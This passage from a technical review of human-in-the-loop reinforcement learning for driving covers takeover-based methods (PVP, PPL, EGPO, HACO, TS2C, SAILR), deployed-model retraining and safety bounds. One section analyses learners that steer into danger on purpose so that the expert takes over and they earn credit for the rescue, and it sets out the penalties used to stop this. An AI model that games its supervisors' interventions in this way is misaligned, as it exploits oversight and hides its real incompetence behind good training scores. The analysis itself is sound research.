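Expanding the first bracket gives twice HACO's contrast plus the squares of both values, and the squares stop the values from growing without limit. In a CARLA test, the bounded version reached 73% success, compared with 27% for the unbounded version. According to the PVP paper, the unbounded values became so large that the network could hardly distinguish good actions from bad ones, and the learner quickly adopted the human's most extreme movements.

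Suppose a person takes over at step 100 because the learner is about to accelerate towards the van. Accelerating there gets the value −1. At step 99 the learner was still driving, and the value of its action there moves towards 0.99 times the value at step 100. For driving, PVP builds on an algorithm called TD3, which uses the learner's own current choice in place of the maximum. As long as the learner would still accelerate at step 100, the target for step 99 is about −0.99, so training also lowers the value of the action that led to the danger. Once the learner has learnt to brake at step 100, the target rises towards 0.99. Without this spreading of values, success in MetaDrive was 22% instead of 86%.

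A simpler design would give a reward of +1 for every human step and −1 for every overridden action. The −1 cannot be assigned, because a reward has to belong to an action the car carried out, with a known next state. With only the +1, the learner earns the most reward by provoking takeovers, and in a preliminary experiment it learnt nothing useful.

PVP also borrows the idea of weighting, drawing half of each training batch from takeovers and half from the learner's own driving. Learners had sometimes forgotten how to pull away at the start of a trip, which people had demonstrated repeatedly but which takes up few steps. Without the equal split, success in CARLA fell from 73% to 33%. However, the person also supplied only 2,800 steps in that run, compared with 6,600 in the full version, so having less human driving to learn from may explain part of the drop.

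PVP's success rate was lower when the simulator's reward was added, at 76% instead of 86% in MetaDrive and 47% instead of 73% in CARLA. The researchers suggest that the reward may conflict with what people want from a driver. Most of these variants were run only once, but the results, like those of the EGPO test, indicate that a learner hardly needs a reward when it can learn from takeovers.

Randomness in the learner's driving did more harm. When the learner sampled its actions from a distribution, as in EGPO and HACO, PVP's success in CARLA dropped to 20%, and the person had to drive almost twice as many steps. Participants reported that the car oscillated and sometimes veered suddenly towards the roadside, which made it hard to respond. Unlike a program, which doesn't tire, a person supervising such an erratic learner produces worse data.

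### Turning one takeover into several preferences

The earlier a supervisor takes over, the worse the state gap becomes, because fewer dangerous states enter the record and the learner has less data on them when it drives alone. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses prediction to fill in the missing states.

Their method, PPL, calculates where the car will go if it repeats the learner's current action for ten steps, or one second. It draws this path on the supervisor's screen, and the supervisor takes over if the path ends badly. PPL assumes that the correction would also have been better than the learner's action a little further along the path. If a person brakes 15 metres behind the van, the method also records that braking is better than accelerating in predicted states that the car never visits, for example at 14, 13, 12 and 11 metres.

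Each such record is a preference between two actions in a predicted state $\tilde s$. The learner minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(b\log\frac{\pi(a_E\mid\tilde s)}{\pi(a\mid\tilde s)}\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(a_E\mid s)\right]$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $b=0.1$. The second part is ordinary cloning of the takeovers. The first falls as the learner makes the person's action more probable than its own old one. There is no Q-network and no reward. The same kind of loss is common in training language models, where people choose the better of two answers.

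The preference part cannot work alone because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The learner can reduce it by making its old action extremely rare without making the person's action likely. With $b=0.1$, the preference part also keeps pushing the ratio higher for a long time. Even when the learner assigns the person's action a thousand times the probability of its own, $\sigma$ is only 0.67. In tests with a driving program as the expert, PPL completed 81% of trips, cloning alone 42%, and the preference part alone 4%.

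Those tests also show that the predicted states are useful because the learner contrasts the expert's action with its own. When the learner cloned the expert's action in the predicted states without marking its own as worse, success was 36%, lower than the 42% achieved by ignoring those states. The expert's braking was right for where the car was, and copying it exactly a few metres further on introduces errors, but braking remains better than accelerating for longer.

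It does not remain true for ever, so the designer has to choose how many predicted states, $L$, to label. The paper proves that, under some conditions and for small $b$,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = O\left(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error left after training, $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the gap between the states the learner visits and the labelled ones, and $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the labels depart from what the expert would really do there. A larger $L$ reduces the gap in states but makes the labels worse. The theorem gives no constants, so it cannot supply the best value. In MetaDrive, Cai and colleagues found it by experiment to be four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

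In the main tests, the method predicted the car's path by running the simulator ahead, which a real car cannot do. Using a simple formula for the car's own motion instead, and assuming all other traffic stayed still, lowered the result from 81% to 78%. That assumption would probably be worse over horizons longer than one second.

The tests in which a program played the expert favour PPL, because the program took over when the predicted path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow, and PPL assumes that takeovers happen for these reasons. People also take over for other reasons. But when real people played the expert, PPL still completed 76% of its test trips after 10,000 steps of training, or about 12 minutes, and none of the other methods exceeded 46%.

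Three papers have now tested overlapping sets of these methods in MetaDrive with human supervisors. The success rates are:

| Method | Li and colleagues | Peng and colleagues (PVP) | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 4% | 5% | – |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 64% | 47% | 23% |
| HACO | 83% | 14% | 11% |
| PVP | – | 86% | 46% |
| PPL | – | – | 76% |
| Steps of training | 30,000–50,000 | 40,000–51,000 | 10,000 |

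The last column is lower partly because training was so short. That cannot explain HACO's fall from 83% to 14%, since HACO trained for longer in the second test. Unfamiliarity with the method is also unlikely to be the reason, because the HACO paper's three authors all worked on PVP too. In the second test, the supervisors used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel and drove 48% of the steps instead of 28%. HACO had already been sensitive to the length of takeovers. The newest method does best in each column, but the size of its lead depends heavily on who supervised and how.

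### Retraining models already on the road

All these learners trained from scratch in a simulator. Cars with driver assistance produce the same kind of shared record every day, because a supervising driver takes over when the system makes a mistake. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used such records to retrain an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns camera and laser-scanner data into a planned path.

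The model ran in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Every tenth of a second, it proposed 32 paths for the next six seconds and followed the one it scored highest. Each takeover triggered a recording of the 30 seconds before and after it. Filtering left 11,162 takeovers, mostly due to missed turns, poor lane changes and failures to avoid obstacles.

Cloning these recordings can teach the model to react late. If a driver takes over to swerve around a street cleaner, the six-second path that starts two seconds before the swerve contains two seconds of the model driving towards the cleaner and four seconds of human correction. A model that imitates this path learns to wait two seconds and then swerve. Some takeovers were also unnecessary, and imitating those teaches the model to abandon a good plan.

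Ren and colleagues describe several recent methods that avoid the problem by using simulation. DRARL infers the likely reason for a takeover and generates similar simulated situations to train on. TakeAD and CoReVLA collect takeovers in simulators from the start, TakeAD from a program and CoReVLA from human drivers. Improvements made in a simulator may not carry over to a real car, so Ren and colleagues work directly with the recordings.

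For late corrections, they move the human driving forward in time. If $p(t)$ is the car's recorded position $t$ seconds from now, the shifted path is

$$p_\Delta(t) = p(t+\Delta) - p(\Delta)$$

with $\Delta$ from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds in steps of half a second. A swerve that began in two seconds now begins in one and a half, one, half a second or at once. The largest shift skips the first half-second of it. The method drops a shifted path whose initial speed or heading differs too much from the car's.

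Shifting a correction can also produce a dangerous path, such as one that ran off the road on a sharply curved ramp. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the shifted paths only as candidates, alongside the model's own 32 proposals and three randomly altered copies of each. If a takeover was unnecessary, one of the model's own plans may be the best candidate.

A second network scores the candidates. On ordinary driving, it learns to prefer the path closest to what the car really did. In the six seconds before a takeover, that lesson gets only a tenth of the weight, and a further loss lowers the score of the recorded path:

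$$\log\left(1+e^{\,q(\tau^*)-\tilde q}\right)$$

Here $q(\tau^*)$ is the score of the recorded path and $\tilde q$ is a kind of average score of the alternatives. The loss treats the takeover only as a sign that something in the recorded path was undesirable. Unlike PPL, it does not assume that the human's action was right, or that any particular alternative was better. When Ren and colleagues instead used pairs that treated the human's path as preferred, the retrained model's success rate was 76%, compared with 81% for this loss.

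The method then replaces the recorded path with the best candidate if a takeover follows within six seconds and the candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. This happened in 34% of the frames before takeovers. Finally, the parts of the model that plan and select paths train on the corrected targets, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

Ren and colleagues tested the result in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from takeover recordings held out of training. The original model passed 416 of them (71%), a model that cloned the recordings passed 442 (75%), and the full method passed 479 (82%). Cloning helped most with left turns across oncoming traffic, where successes rose from 20 to 30 out of 47. In the 245 scenes where other cars cut in, the cloning model passed five fewer than the original, while the full method passed 14 more. That drop fits the worry about late and needless corrections,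 though a difference of five scenes could be chance.

The success rate was 75% with one shift, 76% with three, and 81% with five. The increase from three shifts to five suggests that many drivers intervened at least one and a half seconds after a correction should have begun. It could also come from variation between training runs, which the paper does not report.

In the reconstructed scenes, the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements without reacting to the car. If the retrained model brakes earlier than the original did, the car behind may brake too late or drive straight through it. The recordings also cover only states that the original model reached. The retrained model will reach different dangerous states, which the recordings cannot cover until drivers have taken over from it too.

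## Keeping the learner from relying on the expert

In shared driving, the learner can score well without learning to drive. If it acts badly enough, the expert takes over, and the expert's good driving earns the reward.

### Why provoking takeovers pays

Suppose a half-trained learner earns 1 point per step and crashes after 50 steps, while the expert earns 1.5 points per step and never crashes. At a discount of 0.99, the learner's own driving is worth

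$$\frac{1-0.99^{50}}{1-0.99} \approx 39.5$$

points, and an endless stretch of expert driving is worth 150. If steering towards the edge of the road brings the expert in for good, and training credits the learner with the result, then steering towards the edge is the better choice by about 110 points. The learner doesn't have to plan any of this. The dangerous action simply ends up with the higher Q-value.

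The learner gets credit for the expert's rescues through its Q-network. In TS2C, the Q-network's target uses the mixed policy's next action, so the value of drifting towards the edge includes the rescue that follows. Li and colleagues also describe HACO's proxy value as a value of the mixed policy. EGPO's target uses the learner's own next action, so the credit arrives less directly and depends on the network overestimating untried actions. This is more likely in states where the expert's steps earned good rewards.

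Experiments on both EGPO and HACO removed the countermeasure and left the rest of the method in place. The learners then drove without an expert in the test scenes:

| Version | Success rate | Cost per trip | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO without its takeover limit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 38 |
| EGPO | 0.85 | 0.56 | 388 |
| HACO without its takeover charge | 0.00 | 1.07 | 85 |
| HACO | 0.83 | 0.79 | 349 |

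Both reduced versions drove straight towards the edge of the road. Li and colleagues ran theirs only once, but Peng and colleagues repeated theirs five times, and it never reached a destination. Both still had the terms that lower the value of the learner's rejected actions, so those terms were evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

Training scores do not reveal this failure. Even the full EGPO method had an expert-level success rate from the start of training, because the expert was rescuing the learner. The number of takeovers is a better warning sign. It became extremely high when Peng and colleagues removed the limit.

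Xue and colleagues prove a bound on how much return can disappear when the expert leaves:

$$\left|J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\beta R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}\lVert \pi_E(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1$$

Like the bound on the gap in states, this bound is too loose to help a designer decide how rare takeovers should be. Suppose no reward is negative, and the two policies disagree completely during takeovers and agree everywhere else. The bound is then informative only if the expert drives less than 0.5% of the time.

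### EGPO's limit on takeovers

EGPO applies the Lagrangian method to takeovers instead of collisions. The learner maximises reward subject to a limit $C$ on the number of steps per trip in which the expert drives:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t-\lambda\left(\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c_t-C\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat c_t$ is 1 when the expert drives and 0 otherwise. Peng and colleagues set $C$ to 20. At the EGPO learner's average speed, a full trip takes roughly 250 steps, so the expert can drive about 8% of it before the penalty starts to grow.

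The learner needs to know which actions lead to takeovers later on. EGPO therefore trains a second critic, $Q^C(s,a)$, which predicts the discounted number of takeover steps still to come. It trains like the ordinary Q-network, with the takeover flag in place of the reward. If an action leads to a takeover three steps later that lasts ten steps, its value is

$$0.99^3+0.99^4+\dots+0.99^{12}\approx 9.3$$

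The learner then favours actions with a high value of $Q-\lambda Q^C$, so it is penalised for the drift towards the kerb as well as for the last action before the expert takes over.

The multiplier $\lambda$ determines how much each takeover step costs. After each round of training, EGPO sets it with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that responds to an error, to the error's accumulated total and to its latest change. The error $\delta$ is the average number of takeover steps per trip minus the limit:

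$$\lambda = K_p\,\delta + K_i\sum\delta + K_d\,\Delta\delta,\qquad K_p=5,\quad K_i=0.01,\quad K_d=0.1$$

Peng and colleagues write the sum as an integral and the last term as $\delta/di$, where $i$ counts the training rounds. The usual reading of that term is the change in $\delta$ since the previous round. Suppose takeovers fall from 60 steps per trip to 40, then to 25 and finally to the limit of 20, with no error accumulated beforehand:

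| Takeover steps per trip | $\delta$ | $5\,\delta$ | $0.01\sum\delta$ | $0.1\,\Delta\delta$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 200 | 0.40 | 0 | 200.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 100 | 0.60 | −2.0 | 98.6 |
| 25 | 5 | 25 | 0.65 | −1.5 | 24.15 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.5 | 0.15 |

The penalty shrinks as the learner improves and has almost vanished by the time it meets the limit.

The ordinary Lagrangian update instead adds a multiple of $\delta$ to the old $\lambda$ each time. With a step size of 1, the same four rounds would give multipliers of 40, 60, 65 and 65. The penalty therefore peaks just as the learner meets the limit, and it falls only after takeovers drop below 20. By then the learner may have become far too cautious, and as the penalty falls, takeovers can rise again. Peng and colleagues found this update highly unstable with soft actor-critic, and cite earlier work by Stooke,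 Achiam and Abbeel that traced such swings to the accumulating error.

With EGPO's gains, the first term has nearly all the effect. The accumulated error would have to reach 500 to matter as much as one takeover step above the limit.

Without the controller, the success rate fell from 0.85 ± 0.05 to 0.67 ± 0.10, and total reward fell from 388 to 339. The difference in success is large compared with the variation between the five runs. Cost per trip hardly changed, rising from 0.56 to 0.59, so the controller made the learner more capable but not noticeably safer. The paper lists no step size for the ordinary update, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

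The learner earns about 1.5 points of driving reward per step, so with a multiplier of 98.6, one takeover step would cancel the reward for about 65 steps of progress. Early in training, the learner would then be learning almost entirely to avoid takeovers, which could help explain why EGPO hardly needed a driving reward. This calculation uses the printed formula. Peng and colleagues mention no rescaling, but if their program scales the takeover count or the multiplier, the balance between reward and penalty would be different.

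### HACO's charge by angle

HACO is a later method by three of EGPO's four authors, and it has neither a takeover limit nor a multiplier. It charges the learner at the first step of a takeover, by an amount that depends on the angle between the learner's action $a$ and the person's action $a_E$:

$$c(s,a)=1-\frac{a\cdot a_E}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a_E\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle, so the penalty ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. A second critic, $Q^{int}$, propagates the penalties back to earlier actions, as EGPO's takeover critic does. The learner subtracts $Q^{int}$ from the proxy value with a weight of 1.

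To see what the formula rewards and punishes, write an action as a pair of numbers, steering first and acceleration second, with negative acceleration for braking:

| Situation | Learner | Person | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner accelerates towards the van | (0, 0.8) | (0, −0.8) | 2 |
| Learner steers too little in a bend | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.06 |
| Learner is already braking when a late takeover comes | (0, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | 0 |
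| Learner brakes much too gently | (0, −0.1) | (0, −1) | 0 |

A fixed penalty would be 1 in every row, including the third, where the learner has already corrected its mistake. If people often take over late, this penalizes good and bad actions alike whenever the learner gets near a hazard, and the learner can most reliably avoid the penalty by staying away from hazards altogether.

That probably explains why the flat-charge learner stayed at its starting point. In its single run, it completed no test trips and committed 0.42 violations per trip. Its average reward of 23 points suggests that it moved a little on some trips.

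A flat penalty for takeovers doesn't always make the learner stand still, though. Peng and colleagues also trained EGPO with a human expert, and EGPO counts every takeover step equally, however closely the learner and expert agree. That learner reached its destination in 90% of test trips after 15,000 steps. The task was easier because the experiment used only one training map. But unlike the version of HACO that stood still, EGPO also had a driving reward that made progress worthwhile and an allowance of takeovers it could use without much penalty.

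As the fourth row of the table shows, the angle ignores how hard the driver brakes or steers. A learner that brakes far too gently behind the van therefore receives no penalty, even if it would have crashed. HACO's proxy value can still correct this mistake because it compares the two actions directly. The angle can also exaggerate small differences. If neither driver accelerates or brakes, and one steers 0.01 to the left while the other steers 0.01 to the right, their actions are practically the same, but the penalty is 2.

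Li and colleagues penalize the learner only for the first step of a takeover, because only that action triggered it. The penalty is therefore the same whether the takeover lasts five steps or 100, so HACO discourages the learner from triggering takeovers but does not encourage it to make them shorter. The takeover rate still fell during training.

### TS2C's penalty on the step before

TS2C subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when the next state triggers a takeover. Let $T(s')$ be 1 if the switch calls the expert in state $s'$ and 0 if it doesn't. The target for the learner's Q-value is

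$$y=r-\lambda\,T(s')+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\hat\pi(a'\mid s'),\qquad a'\sim\hat\pi$$

The penalty goes to the action that brought the car into the state where the expert takes over, so its timing suits a switch that depends on the state and not on the proposed action.

Xue and colleagues describe the penalty as applying one step before a takeover, but the formula also applies it during the takeover. If the expert drives for ten steps, the formula penalizes the learner's last action and the expert's first nine, because each of these leads to a state where the switch gives the expert control. The later penalties pass back to the learner's action, which usefully penalizes it more for a long takeover than for a short one. But they also lower the estimated value of the expert's recovery, which is the driving the learner most needs to learn from.

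How large the penalty must be depends on the reward. In the example at the start of this section, a penalty of 1 per takeover step would reduce the value of endless expert driving from 150 points to 50. The learner could earn only 39.5 points alone, so it would still do better by provoking takeovers unless the penalty exceeded about 1.1 per step. As the learner gets better at driving, its own return rises and a smaller penalty is enough, so the risk of it relying on the expert is greatest early in training.

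Xue and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and note that it may need to be adjusted to the scale of the rewards in other environments. They also trained a version without the penalty and concluded from its learning curves that the penalty is important for performance. They don't describe how that learner drove, so we don't know whether it headed for the edge of the road as the EGPO and HACO learners did.

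### SAILR's shortened episodes

SAILR removes the expert's rewards from the learner's data. From the moment the backup policy takes control, the learner's training data treat the trip as finished. If $R$ is the penalty, the learner trains on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\begin{cases}-R & \text{if the switch rejects the action}\\ 0 & \text{at every later step}\\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

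The car continues under the backup policy, but the learner's record ends with the rejected action. For the half-trained learner, provoking a takeover immediately is now worth $-R$ instead of 150, while its own driving is still worth 39.5.

Wagener and colleagues call this the surrogate problem. They prove that with any penalty above zero, every optimal policy for this problem avoids takeovers completely, as long as the switch accepts at least one action in each state.

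A trained learner is never quite optimal, so they also prove bounds for a learner whose return in the surrogate problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

$$\text{added risk}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{R},\qquad \text{lost return}\le\left(R+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)P+\varepsilon$$

The added risk is how much more likely the learner is to reach an unsafe state without the switch than with it, with later failures discounted. The lost return is measured against any other policy, and $P$ is the discounted probability that this other policy would trigger a takeover.

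Their main theorem uses a penalty of 1. Rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, so at a discount of 0.99 the highest possible return is 100. Even when a learner comes within 1 point of the best return, the first bound allows an added risk of 1, so no level of risk is ruled out. A penalty of 10 would reduce that bound to 0.1. It would barely loosen the second bound, where the factor in front of $P$ would rise only from 101 to 110.

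When Wagener and colleagues varied the penalty for the half-cheetah, larger penalties made the learner safer but reduced its return, so the experiments don't support the very large penalties that the bounds seem to favour. They also warn that very large penalties make learning noisy, which would probably increase $\varepsilon$ and cancel part of the benefit. They chose the penalties by hand, settling on 2 for the point robot and 0.1 for the half-cheetah.

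The method can fail if some states offer no acceptable action. Wagener and colleagues give a small example, which can be adapted to driving. A car can wait and earn nothing, or it can earn 1 point by entering a lane where, one step later, every action will trigger a takeover. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, entering is worth $1-0.99=0.01$, so the learner enters. A penalty of 2 would prevent this. But if the takeover becomes unavoidable only after 69 steps or more, discounting reduces that penalty to less than 1 point, and entering is worthwhile again. No fixed penalty works for every delay. In traffic, such a state could arise when a lane closes and there is no gap to merge into.

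Ending the record at the takeover also limits the learner's training data. If the learner triggers a takeover on 5% of its steps, its average recorded stretch is 20 steps long, and it gets little practice at anything that happens later in a trip. It also never trains on the takeover itself. This matters less for SAILR, whose backup policy may only be able to stop, than it would for EGPO, whose expert shows the learner how to continue driving.

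### Side effects

The four penalties differ in which steps they charge and in how much a long rescue costs:

| Method | What the learner pays for | Size of the charge | Does a longer takeover cost more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Every step the expert drives | $\lambda$, set by the controller | Yes |
| HACO | The first step of each takeover | 0 to 2, by angle | No |
| TS2C | Every step that leads to a takeover state | 1 | Yes |
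| SAILR | The rejected action, after which the record ends | 1 in the theorem, 2 and 0.1 in the experiments | No |

Any of these penalties can make the learner too cautious, but the effect depends on the switch. SAILR's switch responds only to danger, so a car parked in a safe place would not trigger it, and only the driving reward gives the learner a reason to move. EGPO's expert would rarely stop on a clear road, so the switch would override a learner that tried to stand still there, and the penalty encourages the learner to keep going. HACO's learner avoids the penalty by matching supervisors who mostly slow the car down, so it tends to drive slowly.

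Penalizing the wrong step is mainly a problem when the expert is a person. A program that checks every proposed action can reject a dangerous one before the car carries it out, so EGPO and SAILR usually penalize the right step. If a person replaced the program, both methods would penalize whatever the learner was proposing when the person reacted. HACO's angle-based penalty reduces this error, and a takeover critic can spread the penalty over earlier steps, but neither can identify the original mistake with certainty.

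The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. EGPO has a limit and three gains to set, but its controller adjusts the penalty automatically as takeovers become rarer. TS2C and SAILR each have one fixed number, which has to suit the scale of the rewards. HACO may still need tuning, even though its penalty always lies between 0 and 2, because its proxy values have no upper limit. If they grow large enough, a penalty of 2 will have little effect on what the learner does.

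None of the four papers tests one method's penalty in another, so it isn't known which penalty works best when the expert, the switch and the rest of the training stay the same.

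## How much danger remains during training

A penalty for takeovers changes what the learner does later, but it cannot prevent an imminent collision. Preventing one depends on the switch and the expert, but the switch may accept a dangerous action, and the expert may crash after taking over. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how often these failures can happen in EGPO, and HACO, SAILR and TS2C have their own guarantees. Researchers have also counted collisions during training, and the counts are much more reassuring than the theorems.

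### What EGPO's theorem limits

Let $I(s,a)$ be 1 if taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads directly to an unsafe state, such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. The theorem limits the expected discounted number of failures under the mixed policy $\hat\pi$:

$$\hat V = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t I(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Peng and colleagues call this a cumulative probability of failure, but it can exceed 1 because a car can collide more than once. At a discount of 0.99, a car that fails with probability $p$ at every step scores $100p$, so a score of 8 means one failure every 12 or 13 steps.

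The theorem rests on one assumption about the expert. In every state, the probability that the expert's next action is unsafe must be at most a small number $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}[I(s,a)] \le \epsilon \quad\text{for all } s$$

### The proof

Start with the expert driving alone. It fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, so its expected discounted number of failures from any state is

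$$V^E(s) \le \epsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.1.

Next, consider how many unsafe actions the switch can let through. It accepts only the set $A(s)$ of actions to which the expert gives a density of at least $\eta$. Every unsafe action in that set therefore adds at least $\eta$ to the expert's own failure probability, which cannot exceed $\epsilon$:

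$$\epsilon \ \ge \int_{A(s)} \pi_E(a\mid s)\,I(s,a)\,da \ \ge\ \eta\int_{A(s)} I(s,a)\,da, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \int_{A(s)} I(s,a)\,da \le \frac{\epsilon}{\eta}$$

The last integral is the total width of the accepted actions that are unsafe. With $\eta = 0.05$, it is at most 0.02 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. If the expert's steering has a standard deviation of 0.1, the accepted range is 0.59 wide, so at most 3.4% of it can be unsafe.

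To turn this into a limit for the mixed policy, the proof uses the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Define the advantage of an action as the extra danger of taking it once and then letting the expert drive:

$$A^E(s,a) = I(s,a) + \gamma V^E(s') - V^E(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The lemma states that

$$\hat V = V^E + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi},\,a\sim\hat\pi}\left[A^E(s,a)\right]$$

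It holds because the values cancel along a trip. Each step adds $\gamma V^E(s')$, and the next step subtracts the same amount once both are discounted to the start of the trip, so only the failures and the starting value $V^E(s_0)$ remain.

When the expert acts, the average advantage is zero by definition. Only the learner's accepted actions contribute:

$$\int_{A(s)}\pi(a\mid s)\left[I(s,a)+\gamma V^E(s')-V^E(s)\right]da$$

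Peng and colleagues drop the last term, since it can only reduce the total. They limit the first term to $\epsilon/\eta$ and the second to $\gamma\epsilon K/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the width of the accepted range in the state where it is widest. Substituting these limits into the lemma gives the theorem:

$$\hat V \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\right)$$

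For the values above and $K = 0.59$, the limit is $0.1 \times (1 + 20 + 58.4)$, or about 7.9. The expert alone would have a limit of 0.1, so the theorem allows shared driving to be about 80 times as dangerous.

A reinforcement learner with no expert could meet that limit. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the most dangerous such learner committed about 24,340 violations in a million steps, which would give it a score of about 2.4 if they were spread evenly. A stricter switch lowers the limit, but even $\eta = 1$ lowers it only to 3.5, and EGPO's performance fell once $\eta$ rose above 0.05.

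### A gap for steering

To bound the first two terms, the proof replaces the learner's $\pi(a\mid s)$ with 1. This is valid for discrete actions, but when steering is continuous, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a probability density and can exceed 1.

The theorem can therefore fail. Suppose the outermost 0.015 of the accepted steering range is unsafe, perhaps because steering that far left hits a parked car. The expert would steer into this strip with probability just under 0.001, so the assumption about the expert holds. Suppose also that the learner has settled on the middle of the strip, with a standard deviation of only 0.0025. The switch then accepts almost everything the learner proposes, and the car fails at almost every step. If every state is like this, the score is close to 100 instead of 7.9.

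This learner is contrived. EGPO trains its learner with soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness, so the learner would normally vary its steering more. But the theorem is supposed to hold for any learner, and it needs two corrections.

Bounding the first term requires a cap on the learner's density. If the density never exceeds $M$, the learner takes an unsafe accepted action with probability at most $M\epsilon/\eta$. A designer can enforce the cap by setting a minimum standard deviation for the learner's steering. A minimum of 0.1 gives $M = 4$ and a probability of at most 0.08, instead of 0.02.

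The second term needs no cap. It averages the expert's future failures, which never exceed $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, over the learner's accepted actions. The probabilities of those actions add up to at most 1, so the term is at most $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, however wide the accepted range is. The repaired theorem is

$$\hat V \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{M}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

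There is also a more direct argument, which Peng and colleagues do not give. Their assumption covers every state, so the performance difference lemma is unnecessary. At any step, the car fails through an accepted action with probability at most $M\epsilon/\eta$ and through the expert's action with probability at most $\epsilon$. Adding these up over the trip gives

$$\hat V \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{M}{\eta}\right)$$

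The table compares the results for the same example:

| Case | Limit on the discounted number of failures |
|---|---|
| Expert driving alone | 0.1 |
| Direct argument, density at most 1 | 2.1 |
| Theorem as published | 7.9 |
| Direct argument, density at most 4 | 8.1 |
| Repaired theorem, density at most 4 | 18.0 |
| Failure at every step | 100 |

The published figure is about right for a learner with this much randomness, although the published proof does not establish it. EGPO's learner also controls acceleration. If both controls had the same spread, its density would peak at about 16, and the direct argument would give a limit of about 32.

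### Can the expert still rescue the car?

The assumption about the expert is a much bigger problem than the density. Suppose the learner is driving at 20 metres per second, five metres behind the broken-down van. Stopping takes about 25 metres even with hard braking, so no driver can prevent the crash. Within a few steps, the car reaches a state where the expert fails with probability 1. Assuming $\epsilon = 0.001$ in every state means assuming that no such states exist.

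The indicator for unsafe actions, $I(s,a)$, is 1 only for the action that leads directly to the collision. The decision to keep accelerating two seconds earlier counts as safe, even though it made the collision unavoidable. EGPO's switch may well reject that decision, since a good expert would be unlikely to make it, but the proof doesn't include this. It relies on the assumption that the expert can drive safely from wherever the learner has left the car.

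The direct argument works under a weaker condition, where $\epsilon$ is an average rather than a maximum over all states. It averages the expert's failure probability over the states the car reaches during shared driving, with later steps discounted. A few states where the expert is bound to fail then raise $\epsilon$ only slightly if the car rarely enters them.

Nobody has measured that average for EGPO. The closest available figure is the expert's test record of 1.26 collisions per trip. At roughly 250 steps per trip, that is about 0.005 per step, five times the value in the example. This figure also comes from states that the expert reached by its own driving, and a half-trained learner may hand over the car in more dangerous ones.

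### When the supervisor can miss something

HACO's guarantee, which Li and colleagues prove in an appendix, follows the same approach but allows for two kinds of human error. The person's own action is unsafe with probability at most $\epsilon$, and a second number, $\kappa$, limits how often the person fails to stop an unsafe action by the learner. The published result is

$$\hat V \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K\right]$$

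where $K$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the person tolerates in any state.

The square on $\epsilon$ is a mistake, since the preceding line of the proof has an unsquared $\epsilon$. With both error rates at 0.001 and $K = 0.59$, the published formula gives 0.21, but the proof supports only 6.0. The proof also repeats EGPO's assumption that the learner's density never exceeds 1.

The published limit can still be rescued. If $\kappa$ is the probability that an unsafe action gets past the supervisor, the direct argument gives

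$$\hat V \le \frac{\epsilon+\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 0.2 in the example and requires no cap on the density. This is close to how Li and colleagues describe $\kappa$ in words. Their formula instead measures the size of the set of unsafe actions that the person would tolerate, and a learner that concentrates on that set could fail far more often.

Like EGPO's theorem, this one assumes that the person can rescue the car from any state. It also requires a low $\kappa$ in every state, which is hard for a supervisor who may react late or look away. An average $\kappa$ is enough for the direct argument, but the only practical way to estimate it is to count the failures while the person supervises.

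### Guarantees that do not assume a rescue

In Wagener and colleagues' method, SAILR, the backup policy only has to be safe at the start of a trip, because the switch compares risks. An action that would take the car to a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe raises the estimated risk, so the switch can block the action before the car gets there.

The proof applies the performance difference lemma to the backup. If the risk estimates are exact and the switch never permits an increase in risk, no accepted action has a positive advantage, so shared driving is at most as dangerous as the backup driving alone from the start.

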